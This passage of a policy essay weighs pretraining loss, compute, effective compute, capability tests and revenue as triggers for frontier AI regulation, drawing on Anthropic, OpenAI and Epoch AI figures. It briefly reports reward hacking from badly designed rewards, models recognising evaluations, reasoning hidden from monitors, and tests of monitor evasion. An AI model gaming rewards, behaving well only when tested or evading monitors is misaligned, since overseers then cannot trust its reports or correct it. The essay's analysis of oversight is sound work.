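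The first objection is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
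| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". That is a serious weakness in a safety limit, because a developer could comply with it and still build a much more capable model. For a given training method, compute instead gives an upper bound but not a lower one.

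Loss tracks capability more closely in Anthropic's recent models than this objection suggests. 机器之心 gives the loss and capability score of seven models from June to November 2026, four released and three internal. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher capability score. However, all seven came from one company within six months, and their scores rose almost steadily over that time, so sorting them by date would have predicted their capability ranking nearly as well.

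Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game pretraining loss. They could change how the learning rate declines at the end of pretraining, train partly on a different objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Porian and colleagues had found that the decline in learning rate lowers loss substantially, so a developer who postponed it could report a higher loss for nearly the same model. The developer would lose little by doing this, because customers do not pay for pretraining loss. To get a lower capability score, it would have to make its product worse or deceive the testers.

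Zach Stein-Perlman made the same criticism in a comment on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but agreed that deliberately spoiling the loss on a known dataset would be trivial. An honest developer might also distort the figure unintentionally by no longer trying to keep it low.

The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with much more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. 机器之心 reports an automated audit of four models that went through the later stages of training at about the same time. The misalignment score, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained models became larger and stronger,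 from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

Four models are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which could have improved its behaviour. OpenAI, by contrast, worries about falling loss because its models can then do more tasks without written reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts that finding but expects better pretraining to also produce better monitors.

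A pretraining limit would also let research continue. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's point that laboratories could use the wait to find better training methods. Progress might then jump once the limit rose.

### Different texts and different tokens

A shared limit on loss requires developers to measure loss in the same way. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokeniser cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If a tokeniser made 30% more tokens from the same text and the total loss stayed the same, GPT-3.5's loss per token would fall from 0.99 to 0.76, the level of GPT-6.2 Astra.

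Loss depends partly on the tokeniser. Measuring it per byte, as DeepMind did for Chinchilla, corrects for this, and several OpenAI employees said in reply to criticism about tokenisers that an adjustment would not be hard. The choice of text is a bigger problem. OpenAI's sample is private code, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. A public sample would let them do so, but developers might train on it, intentionally or not.

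Even an agreed sample of text would favour models trained on similar text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when they combined training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. They decided that loss on a fixed dataset was not a fair way to compare models trained on different collections, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. These scores were noisier than loss but measured something closer to what people care about.

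These difficulties are smaller for a single developer. Mowshowitz would at first accept figures that show only how each developer's models change over time. But a common limit would require much more than each developer tracking its own progress.

### Adjusting compute for better methods

A threshold based on effective compute would keep the familiar unit but account for better methods. It would require agreement on how fast methods improve, as would Anderljung and colleagues' idea of lowering the threshold by a formula.

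*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance falls. Epoch AI estimates that it halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. A study of open models found a yearly fall of about threefold, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025. Patel and Han's experiments imply a slower rate. Over six years, they found a 12-fold saving from better data and 3.7-fold from better models. If the two multiply, the total is 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

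Over three years, Amodei's rate would lower a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to 1.6 × 10²⁴, and Patel and Han's would lower it to 1.5 × 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would exceed the lower of these thresholds, but even the much larger V4-Pro would fall below the higher one.

Better measurements might narrow that range, but there may be no single rate. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, about a millionth of the EU's upper threshold, and many improvements help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, in which a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A regulator would need a separate correction for each method and size of run, but developers keep their best methods secret.

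The correction is also somewhat circular. Measuring how much compute a method saves requires comparing models by loss or test scores, and a rule could use those results directly.

### Testing the finished model

Capability tests come closest to measuring what safety rules are meant to address. EU law already defines systemic risk by a model's capabilities, which it presumes are present when training compute is high enough. Trump's 2026 order relies on classified cyber tests. Faisal reports that Kaplan proposes tracking three things instead of setting a loss limit: a general score such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

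A general capability score can reflect progress that loss does not. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat over the following year and a half.

The score is too imprecise for a legal limit. Epoch AI scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is about as wide as the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's much stronger internal model of November 2026. Results also depend on how testers run a model. In Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI, Claude models used the best internal settings, while OpenAI's models used public ones.

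Tests may become less reliable just as models become more dangerous. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Pachocki expects models near his 0.68 to 0.70 range to be more aware of evaluations, which would make good behaviour in a test less reassuring. A model can also score poorly because the testers did not find the right way to use it.

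The most basic limitation of capability tests is timing. A full test needs a trained model, so a developer cannot use one to decide beforehand whether to secure a training run against theft. Testing before public release may also be too late if the developer already uses the model for its own research. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to employees' and could examine unreleased models. Amodei has suggested a waiting period before a new model does capabilities research, which would give these evaluators time to examine it.

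Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring the company as well as its models. It suggests tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These figures could reveal a dangerous acceleration in AI development between model releases, but outsiders would need deep access to the company to verify them.

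### Counting money

The American state laws already combine compute with a revenue threshold of $500 million, and the July text of the federal FRONTIER Act added expenditure as a measure. A regulator can check both figures in a company's accounts without understanding how a model works.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build, because investors can pay for a training run long before customers do. At the low rental prices in earlier estimates, 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, a seventh of the states' revenue limit. A company with little revenue could train a model at that scale, use it only internally or release it for free, and stay below the limit, while a large company with a weak model could exceed it.

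Measuring a developer's total spending on compute would avoid part of this problem, because it would include experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, much of which the count for a single training run leaves out. Kaplan argues that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI development because all three need it. But total spending would not identify which model is dangerous, and a company that found a cheaper method could reach the same capability with a smaller budget.

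### Compute first, evaluation second

Heim and Koessler want compute only as a first filter, so it does not have to measure capability accurately. For a filter, it matters more when a number becomes available and who can check it:

| Measure | When a developer can know it | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Records of chips and their use |
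| Loss | After pretraining, with earlier forecasts from small runs | The pretrained model and suitable unseen text |
| Effective compute | Before training, if the savings from new methods are known | Chip records and details of the methods |
| Capability tests | After training, with partial results along the way | The model, and enough computing power to run it |
| Revenue or spending | At any time | Company accounts |

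Compute is the only measure in the table that describes a particular training run, is available beforehand and needs no access to the model or its methods. Developers can therefore prepare security and testing before the model exists, and regulators can focus their limited time on a few models.

False alarms matter less in a filter than missed models, so this argument favours a low threshold followed by a cheap first evaluation. If the threshold is too high, the filter misses models it should catch, as with the Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP. A startup with an ordinary model would lose little if crossing a lower threshold led only to a short evaluation, but Sacks's objection about costs would be much stronger if crossing it triggered every duty in the law.

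Even a low threshold might not work for long. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of capability than loss. He thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even without limiting its pace of research. Regulators would then have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more ordinary models as well as dangerous ones. They could add other triggers, such as a developer's total compute or a high score on an earlier model, but those require the closer access that a compute threshold was meant to avoid.
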